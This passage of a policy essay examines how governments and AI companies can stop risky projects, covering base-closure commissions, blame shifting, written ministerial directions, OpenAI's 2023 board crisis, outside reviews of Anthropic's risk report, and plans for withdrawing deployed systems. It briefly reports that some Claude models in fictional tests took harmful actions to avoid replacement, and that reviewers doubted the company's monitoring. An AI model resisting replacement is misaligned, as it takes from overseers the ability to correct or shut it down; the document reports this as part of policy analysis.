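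The people who measure whether a trigger has occurred should not be those who would suffer from the stop. The Pentagon's cost office is part of the defence department, but its budget does not depend on any one missile. Anthropic's own staff decide whether its models have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with them that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can help only if they see enough of the company's data.

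Who can change the rule also matters. A defence secretary can certify a programme but cannot repeal Nunn–McCurdy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The company publishes a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. A delay of two or three months between publishing a weaker rule and applying it would give critics time to object. It would also make it harder to weaken a trigger in response to a model that was about to reach it. Companies would still need a quick way to correct mistakes. Under its first policy, Anthropic completed one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra time made the tests better, and it then extended the interval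 to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

Suspending a trigger should be difficult, but not so difficult that people refuse to admit the trigger has occurred. After a critical breach, a weapons programme must be restructured, and its money may have to come from other programmes. Anthropic sets itself a less demanding rule. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are just as dangerous, the chief executive, the board and the trust must all approve the risk report. GovAI suggests going further, for example by requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

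A company also has to decide whether a trigger should force a stop or only a public decision. A forced stop best protects the chief executive from blame, but it is expensive when the alarm is false and gives staff a reason to interpret test results generously. Requiring only a public decision leads to fewer needless stops but leaves her open to blame, because she again has to choose. A company could combine the two by pausing automatically for a short, fixed time and then requiring the chief executive and the board to sign a published explanation before work resumes. Suppose a short pause costs 10, cancelling a project costs 100, and nine alarms in ten are false. Pausing for ten alarms would cost 100, while cancelling a project after each one would cost 1,000. The company could still cancel the one dangerous project for another 100.

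## Can handing the decision to someone else protect those who stop a project?

Delegating a decision, or a binding part of it, to another body can protect people who want to stop something but fear the blame. The US Congress used delegation to close about 100 large military bases that its members had defended for years. Delegation works much less well when the original decision maker can easily take the decision back, or when the new body has formal authority but depends on people who oppose the stop. Unlike an automatic rule, a commission can examine each case before anything closes.

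### How Congress closed its bases

By the 1980s the United States had thousands of military bases, many of which it no longer needed. Kenneth Mayer, a political scientist writing for the Cato Institute in 1999, cites Fort Douglas in Salt Lake City, which the army founded in 1862 to protect telegraph and stagecoach routes. By the 1980s much of what remained stood in the middle of a university campus, and people knew it mainly for its comfortable surroundings and the ski resorts nearby. Even so, Utah's members of Congress had defeated an attempt to close it.

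Most members of Congress agreed by then that some bases had to close, as long as the bases were not in their own districts. They also distrusted the defence department. When Congress asked for budget cuts in 1986, the defence secretary offered to close three bases, each in the district of a leading Democrat. A 1977 law already required the department to carry out long studies before closing a base, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*, no major base closed between 1977 and 1991.

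In 1988 Congress gave an independent commission the choice of which military bases to close. The defence secretary appointed all 12 members, which led to complaints of partisanship, so Congress changed how members were chosen for the rounds of 1991, 1993 and 1995. The president nominated eight commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. Under the law, he was to consult the leaders of both parties in Congress about six of them. No more than a third of the commission's staff could be on loan from the defence department, and the commissions met only in years without a federal election. For the 2005 round Congress added a ninth member to prevent ties (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

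From 1991 each round followed the same steps:

1. The defence department published its criteria, then proposed a list of bases to close or shrink.
2. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checked the department's analysis.
3. The commission held public hearings, and could add bases to the list or remove them.
4. The president accepted the whole list or sent it back. If he also rejected the revised list, the round ended.
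5. Congress had 45 days to pass a resolution rejecting the whole list. If it did nothing, the department had to carry out the closures within six years.

The commissioners changed the department's list of proposed closures. In 1991 they kept open four bases that the defence secretary had wanted to close, and in 1995 they added two large depots that the Air Force had wanted to keep.

### Why Congress could reject only the whole list

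Members of Congress could have saved the bases one at a time by trading votes. Suppose that each of 30 closures costs its own district 100 and saves taxpayers 150, shared equally among the 435 House districts. If members vote on a single base, closing it saves every other district only about 0.3, which a member would gladly give up in return for a colleague's help on something else. If they vote on all 30 together, the closures save each of the 405 unaffected districts about 10, and those districts' members can outvote the 30 who lose.

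In 1991 the House voted 364 to 60 against blocking the list. Mayer reports that attempts to reject the lists usually failed by at least seven to one. Local opponents had little success in court either, because the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1994 that judges could not review the closure decisions. One justice wrote that Congress had chosen to "bind its hands" so that it could not take the package apart.

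The procedure also let members oppose a closure in public without preventing it. During the 1995 debate, Frank Tejeda, who represented San Antonio, told the House that his speech was probably a "primal scream" and a fruitless protest. His constituents could see that he was on their side, and the depot in his city still went on the closure list. Closures went ahead unless Congress acted, so omission bias probably gave some protection to members who said nothing.

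EPA's *Comparing BRAC Rounds* (2013), which reproduces a defence department presentation from 2005, gives these figures for the five rounds of Base Realignment and Closure, or BRAC:

| Round | Major closures | Cost, $ billion | Yearly savings, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1991 | 26 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 1993 | 28 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 1995 | 27 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 2005 (forecast) | 25 | 22.8 | 4.4 |

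The first four rounds led to 97 major closures, about a fifth of the 495 major domestic bases that GAO counted. Hardly any bases had closed in the decade before, so this is strong evidence that the procedure changed what Congress would accept. The end of the Cold War also helped, because the armed forces were shrinking and Congress wanted to reduce the deficit.

### Why there has been no round since 2005

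Political interference in the 1995 round made Congress reluctant to approve another. The two depots that the commission had added were in California and Texas, states with many votes in presidential elections. The Clinton White House accepted the list but announced that it would keep most of the jobs at the depots by having private contractors do the work there. The president seemed to have found a way to save bases that mattered to him, a power that Republicans in Congress had given up. Congress refused the department's request for two more rounds, and the next one did not come for ten years.

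The Defense Department forecast one-time costs of $21 billion for the 2005 round of base closures, but they rose to $35.1 billion, mostly because of new construction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. The department had used the round to reorganise its forces as well as to save money, and some of the changes were never going to pay for themselves.

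The defence department asked for another round every year from 2012 to 2017, and Congress declined each time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025), the department has not asked since. *Base Instincts* (2025), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns for lower spending, attributes the refusals largely to the costs of the 2005 round and to fear of local job losses. Members of Congress may overestimate those losses. Several studies that Mayer cites found that closures did less economic damage than predicted and that most communities were eventually better off, but the recovery could easily come after the next election.

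The size of the savings is also in doubt. The department claims $12 billion a year from all five rounds, but GAO concluded in 2022 that the department's estimates were probably no longer valid. Anyone who asks a legislature to delegate painful decisions again will need better records of what the last round achieved.

Each law that set up the commissions covered a fixed number of rounds: one under the 1988 law, three under the 1990 law and one under the 2001 law. Congress therefore never had to repeal anything to end the process. This probably made it easier for members to agree, because they gave up the decision only for a limited time. It also meant the protection disappeared once members decided the arrangement had become unfair or too expensive.

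### When politicians will give up a decision

Weaver argues that commissions work best when leaders disagree only modestly about the substance of a policy but need "a collective fig leaf" against angry voters. Base closures met that condition, and the commission whose proposals led to the 1983 rescue of the Social Security pension system met it to some extent. Even that commission nearly failed, although the programme was months away from being unable to pay full benefits.

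Weaver judges that commissions have failed more often than they have succeeded. A later commission on the federal deficit could not reach the supermajority it needed to submit its plan formally to Congress. In 2001 President George W. Bush required members of a Social Security commission to accept five principles in advance. Democrats said he had stacked the commission, which offered several options instead of one recommendation. Legislators who disagree about the goal will not give binding power to a commission that might choose the other side's policy.

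For AI, the condition is easiest to meet in a government that already has many automated systems. Suppose a city runs 40 of them and every party on the council accepts that some are inaccurate. The council could ask a commission to test all 40 and list those to withdraw, then vote on the whole list. No councillor would have to single out a system that a colleague had backed, and each department would lose something while the whole city benefited.

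Congress would probably refuse to let a commission decide on a general halt to training frontier models, because American politicians disagree about whether to slow down at all. A frontier developer also can't easily copy the package vote, which decides several closures together. A board that is considering one model has no other closures to include, and everyone who worked on that model will know that their project was the one stopped.

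### Does blame follow the decision?

Laboratory evidence suggests that handing over a decision also shifts much of the blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people into groups of four. One person could choose between 5 points for everyone and an unfair split of 9 points each for the chooser and a second person and 1 point each for the other two. The chooser could also hand the decision to the second person, who gained just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the rest of the group.

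When choosers picked the unfair split themselves, they received most of the punishment. When they delegated and the second person picked it, most of the punishment moved to the second person. Choosers seem to have expected this, because they delegated much more often when punishment was possible than when it was not. The punishment shifted even though everyone could see who had handed over the decision and that both people stood to gain.

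The experiment lasted minutes and involved small sums, and the person who delegated lost control of the result. A chief executive who asks an outside reviewer for advice keeps control, so less of the blame would probably shift to the reviewer. The game also tested a selfish choice, whereas a justified stop hurts some people to protect others.

An experiment on public services found that the choice of delegate matters. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (2016), Oliver James and colleagues asked 1,000 people in England about poorly maintained local streets. They randomly assigned each person to be told that the service was run by local politicians, by a unit within the council, or by a private firm under contract, or to be told nothing about who ran it.

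People who read that politicians managed the work blamed them more than did people who read nothing about who managed it. Delegating the work to the council's own unit reduced the blame compared with having politicians manage it. Delegating it to a private firm did not, even though writers on blame usually expect contracting out to protect politicians. This may be because people hold politicians responsible for choosing the contractor.

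If this result carries over, a minister who wants protection should prefer a permanent public body to a consultancy hired for the occasion. An AI company would find this protection harder to get, because its evaluators are usually either its own staff or outsiders who work with its permission. But James and colleagues studied a service that had failed, not one that somebody had stopped, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on halted AI projects.

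### How blame came back in Berlin

Blame shifted to a delegate can return if the problem lasts. Berlin's suburban railway, the S-Bahn, belonged to a subsidiary of Deutsche Bahn, the national railway company owned by the federal government. The city-state of Berlin bought the train services from the subsidiary under contract. After a wheel broke in May 2009, the subsidiary failed to carry out safety inspections it had promised, and the federal rail regulator made it take much of the fleet out of service. At the worst point that year, only about a quarter of the trains were running.

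This left the public with several parties to blame: the operator's managers, its parent company, the federal government that owned the parent, and the Berlin politicians who had signed the contract. Bach and Wegrich (2019), in *The politics of blame avoidance in complex delegation structures*, analysed press coverage to see who was blamed and how they responded. With so many bodies involved, it was difficult to hold any one of them responsible. At first the operator and its parent received most of the criticism, and the operator's top managers lost their jobs that summer. Politicians became central to the dispute only gradually.

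Those under attack mainly tried to blame others, but this became less useful over time. A politician can say in the first week that a contractor has failed. After months of missing trains, passengers want to know why she has not replaced the contractor or written a stricter contract. She may also have given away the powers she now needs to fix the problem.

The S-Bahn crisis was a long maintenance failure, so it is only a partial guide to a deliberate stop. Still, it suggests that delegation protects someone who orders a short pause better than someone who withdraws a service for a year. If an outside panel suspends a city's benefits software for two weeks, the mayor can refer complaints to the panel. But if claimants are still waiting for payments six months later, they will blame the mayor whatever the panel's legal powers.

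### The written direction

The British government has a procedure that leaves the decision with the minister but makes it much harder for her to deny having made it. The most senior civil servant in a department is normally its accounting officer, who answers personally to parliament for how the department spends money. Before a project goes ahead, this official has to judge whether the spending is lawful, proper, good value and feasible. If the spending fails any of these tests and the minister still wants to proceed, the official asks for a written direction, in which the minister has to order the spending.

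The official must obey a lawful direction, and the minister becomes responsible for the decision. The department normally publishes the letters, and it sends them to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can then ask the minister to explain the decision.

In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the senior official at the Home Office, told Priti Patel, the home secretary, that he could not show that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would be good value, because the evidence that it would deter others was too uncertain. Patel directed him to proceed. The Supreme Court found the policy unlawful in 2023, and a new government cancelled it in July 2024, saying it had cost £700 million and only four people had gone to Rwanda, all volunteers.

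The direction did not stop the scheme, and Patel had left the Home Office almost two years before it was cancelled. But nobody needed a public inquiry to find out whether officials had warned her about the cost or who had decided to proceed. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, a royal commission spent months establishing what officials had told ministers.

A written direction raises the decision maker's share of the blame if a project goes wrong (*a* in the earlier comparison). The procedure probably has most of its effect before anyone writes a letter, since a minister who learns that her official will ask for a direction may change the plan instead of issuing one.

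Ministerial directions have limits. Some are routine. In 2020, ministers gave many of them so that officials could spend money quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A minister who strongly believes in a policy may be proud to sign one. Because the procedure also protects the official, the official might stop resisting sooner. It also covers spending better than other kinds of harm, so a dangerous system that is cheap, lawful and effective could pass all four tests.

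An AI company could adopt a similar rule for safety. If the head of safety advised against releasing a model, the chief executive could still release it, but only by signing an instruction that repeated the advice and gave her reasons for overriding it. A copy would go to every director that day and to an outside body within a month. The rule would add almost no work when the two agreed. The head of safety's post would need to be protected, because a chief executive could otherwise avoid signing such instructions by appointing someone who would never ask for one.

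### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to replace the company's chief executive, but found that this guaranteed little. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and its board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but giving no example.

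Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on its board. It offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Many had money at stake, because the company was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, also signed the letter. Within five days the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

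The directors were trying to replace the company's leader, not to halt a model. A law firm's review for OpenAI later concluded that they had acted within their authority, and that they did so because of a loss of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about how staff would react to a safety pause, but good evidence that a board needs employees and suppliers of computing power to accept its decisions. If the directors had ordered a long halt in training, staff could have made the same threat, and a rival with enough chips could have restarted the work.

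The OpenAI board's silence made matters worse. Experiments suggest that new information can reduce the penalty for leaders who change course, but OpenAI's staff had none to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. A board that expects to stop a project could agree beforehand on what to tell employees on the first day, and ask the largest investors how they would respond.

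OpenAI has since changed its structure. Under terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, a safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards or halt a release. The committee can therefore take responsibility for a delay in place of the chief executive, but it would still have to rely on OpenAI's staff to tell it what was wrong with the model.

### Power to advise, to publish and to stop

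People often call a body "independent oversight" without saying what it can do. Private advice gives a decision maker little protection from blame for stopping, because outsiders don't know that she followed it. Published advice protects her if it supports the stop, and makes it riskier to continue if she ignores it. A body that can order a stop itself takes over most of the blame for doing so, provided that its order holds. The main bodies differ as follows:

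| Body | Advise | Publish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-closure commission | Yes | Yes, with public hearings | Yes, unless the president or Congress rejected the whole list |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Yes | Yes, but it explained very little | In law, but staff and an investor could defeat it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Anthropic publishes the main reports | Mostly indirectly, through the directors it elects |
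| METR | Yes | Yes, except for confidential evidence | No |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes, from day to day | Only if its agreement allows | Only if a contract or law says so |

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could elect a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority. A trustee who thought a model was too dangerous to train could not order the company to stop. The trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace some of them, and the board would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. That could take longer than the training run. The only power the Trust has that is more direct than this is its vote on the risk report when Anthropic justifies a risky model by pointing to its rivals.

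The trust could still protect a chief executive who wanted to pause, because shareholders who objected would find it harder to remove her if the trust had chosen most of the directors. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust's protection is therefore strongest when shareholders are divided or only mildly annoyed. Nobody has yet seen the trust defend an expensive halt against determined investors.

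METR can publish its findings but has no power to stop a project. On 20 October 2026, it released a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

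METR's staff had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is useful to outsiders, who would otherwise have had only Anthropic's account, though they have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see. A chief executive who wanted to delay a model could cite the doubts about safeguards, while one who wanted to continue could cite the conclusion that risk was low. If people remember an outside review's conclusion and forget its reservations, it could give executives who continue the same cover that the Ombudsman's report gave Robodebt's ministers.

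A periodic review also arrives late. METR's review came about three months after the date it assessed, which is a long time when competing developers are often only a few months apart. An embedded evaluator would work inside a developer throughout the year, with access to its systems, but answer to someone else. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They watch the work, talk to operators and report to the commission, which can order a plant to shut down.

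An embedded evaluator could tell a board about a failed safety test the same day. She could also confirm that a pause was real, which outsiders could not do when Anthropic and OpenAI paused training in 2026. A chief executive could then answer critics who suspected her of presenting a planned break as caution.

Inspectors who spend years working alongside the people they oversee may come to share their opinions. The nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to new sites, generally within seven years, to keep them independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. The problem could be worse for AI, because few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and its developer might want to hire them. Evaluators also have a reason to stay quiet if their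 access depends on the company's goodwill.

### The accountability objection

If a commission takes the blame for stopping a project, voters or shareholders may be unable to punish anyone if the decision was bad. Mayer thought the base closures were overdue but disliked that a largely unaccountable commission had made them "in a political vacuum". Members of Congress had avoided a choice they were elected to make, and voters could not remove the commissioners.

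Hood's point that fear of blame can help establish who is responsible partly answers this, and the written direction is a good example. Civil servants who ask for one protect themselves by creating a document that parliament can use to see exactly whom to question. A minister who lets six agencies share a decision also protects herself, but she leaves parliament with six people who can each blame another.

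The base-closure commissions fall between these examples. They applied published criteria, held hearings and produced a public list, which an elected president had to approve. The public learned more about their decisions than it usually does about those within an AI company. But a town that lost its base could not vote the commissioners out and had little chance of winning in court.

Delegates also have incentives to avoid blame. Someone whose only job is to prevent accidents may expect severe blame for approving a dangerous model and hardly any for delaying a harmless one. She would be in roughly the same position as the health ministers who suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine, and might stop projects too often. Publishing how often her warnings turned out to be justified would help a little, though a stop that prevented an accident will often look like a false alarm. Making her responsible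 for the consequences of delay as well as for safety would help more, but a developer could use that responsibility to press her for a quick approval.

A company could limit the damage from an overcautious delegate by letting them order only temporary stops. For example, an embedded evaluator might have the power to halt a training run for ten days, after which the chief executive could restart it only by signing a written direction that set out the evaluator's objection. The chief executive would face less blame for the halt, because someone else ordered it, and more for restarting without good reason. Shareholders could question the chief executive about the restart and the evaluator about the halt.

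## How can the cost of stopping be lowered before a stop is needed?

An organisation can make a project easier to stop by keeping an alternative ready and limiting what depends on the project, but it has to do most of this before anyone knows whether the project will fail. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

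Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He accepted that this usually costs more at the start. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody can tell how much to spend on correctability. Someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, and the mistakes may turn out to be trivial. Croy would settle for including some correctable options among those under development. His objection has less force for an automated benefits system, because governments have already seen such systems fail in several ways.

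The earlier comparison of blame suggests that ordinary budgeting undervalues correctability. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a serious warning, after which stopping would cost 100 and continuing would do expected damage of 200. The decision maker would face blame of 90 for stopping and 60 for continuing. A fallback that costs 5 would cut the cost of stopping to 60. If she would stop anyway, the fallback saves 40 in one case out of ten, or 4 on average, which is less than it costs. But she has a personal reason to continue, because she would be blamed less for it. The fallback lowers her blame for stopping to 54, so she stops, at a cost of 60 instead of 200. That saves 140 in one case out of ten, or 14 on average, nearly three times what the fallback costs.

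### Spending and testing in stages

A government that funds a project in stages has less to write off if it stops the project. The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) recommended staged funding for new technologies such as AI, with each payment based on progress rather than forecasts. Estonia has funded digital projects in a similar way since 2022, and a dedicated team checks what the projects have delivered.

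Suppose a £10 million project gets £1 million for a prototype, £2 million for a trial and £7 million for the full system. If the trial fails, the minister has to explain a loss of £3 million. Late cancellations can be far more embarrassing. *MPs urge government to probe root causes* (Lago, 2026) reports that eight abandoned road schemes cost Britain's transport department £472 million in one year's accounts.

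Staged funding requires reviews that take staff time, and suppliers may charge more for work that could end at the next review. It also makes good projects easier to cut. The British review found that some departments had cut already agreed projects because they were short of money. There is little evidence yet that staged funding leads to earlier stops. According to the UK government's *Changing how we fund digital work*, departments began testing it in September 2025, and the government planned to compile evidence of its benefits in December 2026.

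A pilot is easier to end if the agency has already published which results would end it. Gallagher (2026), a director at the National Audit Office, suggests in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* that audit committees ask whether departments have clear criteria for stopping, expanding or redesigning their AI pilots. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot had measures of this kind, which helped an alderman end it.

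Published criteria reduce flexibility, because a system that narrowly misses its target may still be better than the clerks. The pilot also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a system makes a serious error in one claim out of 1,000, a pilot with 500 claims has a 61% chance of containing no such error. With 5,000 claims, the chance is below 1%, but the pilot takes longer and exposes more people to the error.

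Pilots can also end for reasons unrelated to their results. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reports that Britain's science department closed four AI pilots, including a tool that summarised policy for civil servants and another that supported pharmacists.

### Fallbacks, contracts and dependence

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that AI developers and their customers agree on fallbacks before anything goes wrong, especially where an interruption could endanger people. A customer might return to an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff.

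Keeping an older system ready costs money for maintenance and security updates, and someone has to remember how to use it. Gallagher warns that relying on automation can cause an organisation to lose important knowledge. A caseworker who has not decided a claim by hand for three years will be slow at first, so staff need regular practice. A fallback can also make people feel safer than they are. O'Brien and colleagues point out that limiting the use of AI in the first place may be safer in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

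Contracts can prevent a stop from turning into a legal dispute. A developer that promises its service will work 99.9% of the time can be offline for less than nine hours a year, so a week's suspension would break the promise. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include emergency exceptions in their contracts and agree on any refunds beforehand, to reduce the pressure to restart a dangerous model. Customers may want a discount for accepting these exceptions.

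A customer also needs the right to leave at short notice, with its records in a form another system can read. These terms can also raise the price, because the supplier has to allow for losing the work, but leaving without them can be even more expensive. The British review found that officials often consider only one supplier, partly because switching is costly and risky.

An organisation can also limit how many of its services depend on one model. *Deployment corrections* lists, as one option, a cap on the number of applications that customers can build on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few users depended on either by then, and worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models once they are part of many other products.

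Such limits create duplication. An agency that runs its tax enquiries on one model and its benefits claims on another has to test both, pay two suppliers and perhaps accept a weaker model for one service. It gains little if both models have the same fault, and it can't change how much the rest of society depends on either model.

### Paying the people who lose

Germany paid power companies to stop burning coal. A 2020 law set a 2038 deadline for ending coal-fired power and set compensation of €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG, the two main producers of power from lignite, or brown coal. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) explains that Germany negotiated with these companies because their power plants depended on nearby mines and because two owners were too few for a competitive auction. For plants that burn hard coal, Germany planned yearly auctions until 2026, followed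 by compulsory closure without compensation, which gave owners a reason to settle early.

Germany considered closing the lignite plants without compensation but judged that this would interfere more with the owners' property rights. The payments resemble Weaver's strategy of throwing good money after bad, except that Germany paid to end the activity rather than continue it.

Lost profits are difficult to estimate, and companies benefit from exaggerating them. The European Commission, which has to approve such payments, doubted that the lignite plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years, as Germany's calculation assumed. It also objected to the use of 2018 price projections, because carbon prices had since risen and made coal less profitable. The Commission eventually approved the full €2.6 billion for RWE, which had meanwhile agreed to close its plants by 2030.

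The payment to LEAG depends less on such forecasts. According to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*, it covers lost profits and the costs of helping employees move to new jobs. European Newsroom reports that €1.2 billion is for fixed costs, mainly restoring the mines and supporting workers, and that LEAG gets this money no matter when it closes its plants. The other €550 million is a maximum and depends on conditions.

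A frontier developer's lost profits would be even harder to estimate, since rivals can make a model obsolete within months. A developer that expected compensation might also take more risks. Compensation would be easier to justify for people who had relied on the model, such as the owners of a small company whose only product was built on it. Compensation can also take years to arrange. Germany appointed the commission that planned its coal exit in 2018, and LEAG's payment won approval about seven years later. If an AI system may have to stop within days, its contract should already contain a formula for compensation.

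### Withdrawing a deployed model

O'Brien and colleagues wrote one of the first detailed proposals for dealing with a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for incidents, monitor their systems, respond, and then repair the damage and learn from it. Their main idea is that a developer has many choices between doing nothing and shutting the model down:

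| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block people who misuse the model, or allow only approved customers |
| Restrict frequency | Limit the number of prompts per hour |
| Restrict abilities | Filter dangerous answers, or reduce how much text the model can process at once |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut its power or destroy it |

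A developer can combine these responses. If criminals were using a model to plan cyberattacks, the developer could cut off most customers but keep the model running for hospitals that had no safe alternative. Smaller steps harm fewer people and are easier to defend, so a manager can order them on weaker evidence. Some steps could be triggered automatically, though thresholds that are too sensitive would cause needless interruptions and lead staff to ignore alarms.

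The proposal also calls for deciding clearly who may order each response. In one of its invented scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team shuts the model down under a plan written beforehand.

O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to shut down a model because doing so can break customers' products, damage the developer's reputation and lead to lawsuits if its contracts do not allow for a shutdown. Customers may also move to a less careful competitor and never return. One suggestion is for developers to insure each other through a mutual club, as shipowners do, which would cover some of a member's losses when it had to withdraw a model. The club would need rules to stop careless members from relying on the others to cover their losses. The scheme would also work only where the developer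 controls access to the model, which rules out models that anyone can download.

Since then, companies have gained more experience with retiring models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. On 23 November 2026, for example, it told customers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January. The notice gives customers time to test a replacement, but a company might have to withdraw a dangerous model much sooner.

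Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It describes this as a low-cost step that would avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Because Anthropic can bring a model back, a mistaken withdrawal is easier to correct, and an executive can present the withdrawal as less final. But stored weights do not keep a customer's service running, and thieves could still steal a dangerous model that the company had kept.

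Keeping old models in use is much more expensive. Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising to do the same for other models (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

Anthropic also had a safety reason for the commitments. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement took harmful actions to avoid it when they had no other way to object. The company hopes that preserving models' weights will make retirement less threatening to them. If that works, it would remove an obstacle to stopping that does not exist for coal plants or welfare software.

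### Acting quickly or gradually

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how governments end programmes. Birchall's *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs* cites Eugene Bardach's 1976 argument that governments seldom try to end programmes and seldom succeed. A programme that does end goes either with a "bang", a single decision that usually follows a long struggle and a change of government, or with a "whimper", a slow loss of resources.

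In 1978, Robert Behn offered 12 hints for officials who want to end a programme. *Terminating Public Programs* (1997) lists them and tests them on changes to public health insurance in Tennessee. Several rely on speed and surprise, such as not floating trial balloons, inhibiting compromise, and avoiding legislative votes. Others fit the measures above, such as accepting higher costs in the short term, buying off the beneficiaries, and ending only what is necessary. Behn also advised officials to promote the replacement instead of the termination. For example, an agency could announce a faster claims service and present the old system's closure as one part of it.

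The advice to act quickly conflicts with gradual withdrawal. If an agency phases out an AI system over two years, the supplier and satisfied users have two years to organise against it, and a compromise may leave the worst part running. If the agency switches the system off overnight, the shutdown may harm people who depend on it more than the fault would have. Publishing stop criteria for a pilot is also a way to test how people would react to a shutdown.

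An agency can avoid much of this conflict by deciding quickly and withdrawing gradually. It could stop accepting new users on the first day, announce a final date, and let existing users move to the replacement before then. This suits a wasteful or mediocre system, but a dangerous one has to stop at once, which is tolerable only if the fallback already works. Behn's advice to avoid votes is harder to accept in a democracy, because a legislature might have good reasons to keep the programme.

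Other writers of the time wanted to make endings more normal. In *On tolerating policy and organizational termination*, Biller (1976) suggested savings banks, insurance policies and salvage specialists for programmes that close. In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, DeLeon (1977) wanted agencies to have incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the deficient ones. A department would have such an incentive if it could keep half the money it saved by closing an AI system, though it might then close a useful system to get the money.

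Making programmes easier to end for good reasons also makes them easier to end for poor ones. After New Zealand's 2008 election, a new government ended two programmes for cutting carbon emissions in public bodies. Birchall concluded that ideology was the main reason, although money and inefficiency may have contributed.

### A benefits agency that can switch off its AI within a week

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a week. Simple software renews 3,000 of them, and 140 caseworkers decide 50 each. A new AI system will decide 8,000 claims, including the renewals, and leave 2,000 difficult ones to 40 caseworkers. Of the other 100 caseworkers, 60 will fill vacancies on the agency's telephone lines and 40 will leave. At £40,000 for each of these 100 caseworkers, the agency will save £4 million a year before paying for the AI.

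To be able to switch the AI system off, the agency keeps the old software running for £300,000 a year. Its 60 telephone staff also spend one day in ten deciding claims by hand, which is equivalent to six full-time staff and costs £240,000. Together these measures cost about 14% of the savings. The agency also keeps payments on a separate system, so people already receiving benefits will still be paid if the AI stops.

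The contract lets the agency leave with seven days' notice for a fixed fee of three months' payments. The supplier must hand over all case records in a format that the old software can read. The agency introduces the AI in stages, starting with 5% of claims, then 25%, then 80%, and practises switching it off at each stage. If a serious fault appears, it follows this plan:

| Day | Action |
|---|---|
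| 1 | The head of operations stops the AI from refusing claims or demanding repayments, without waiting for the minister |
| 2 | The old software takes over renewals, and the 60 telephone staff return to claims |
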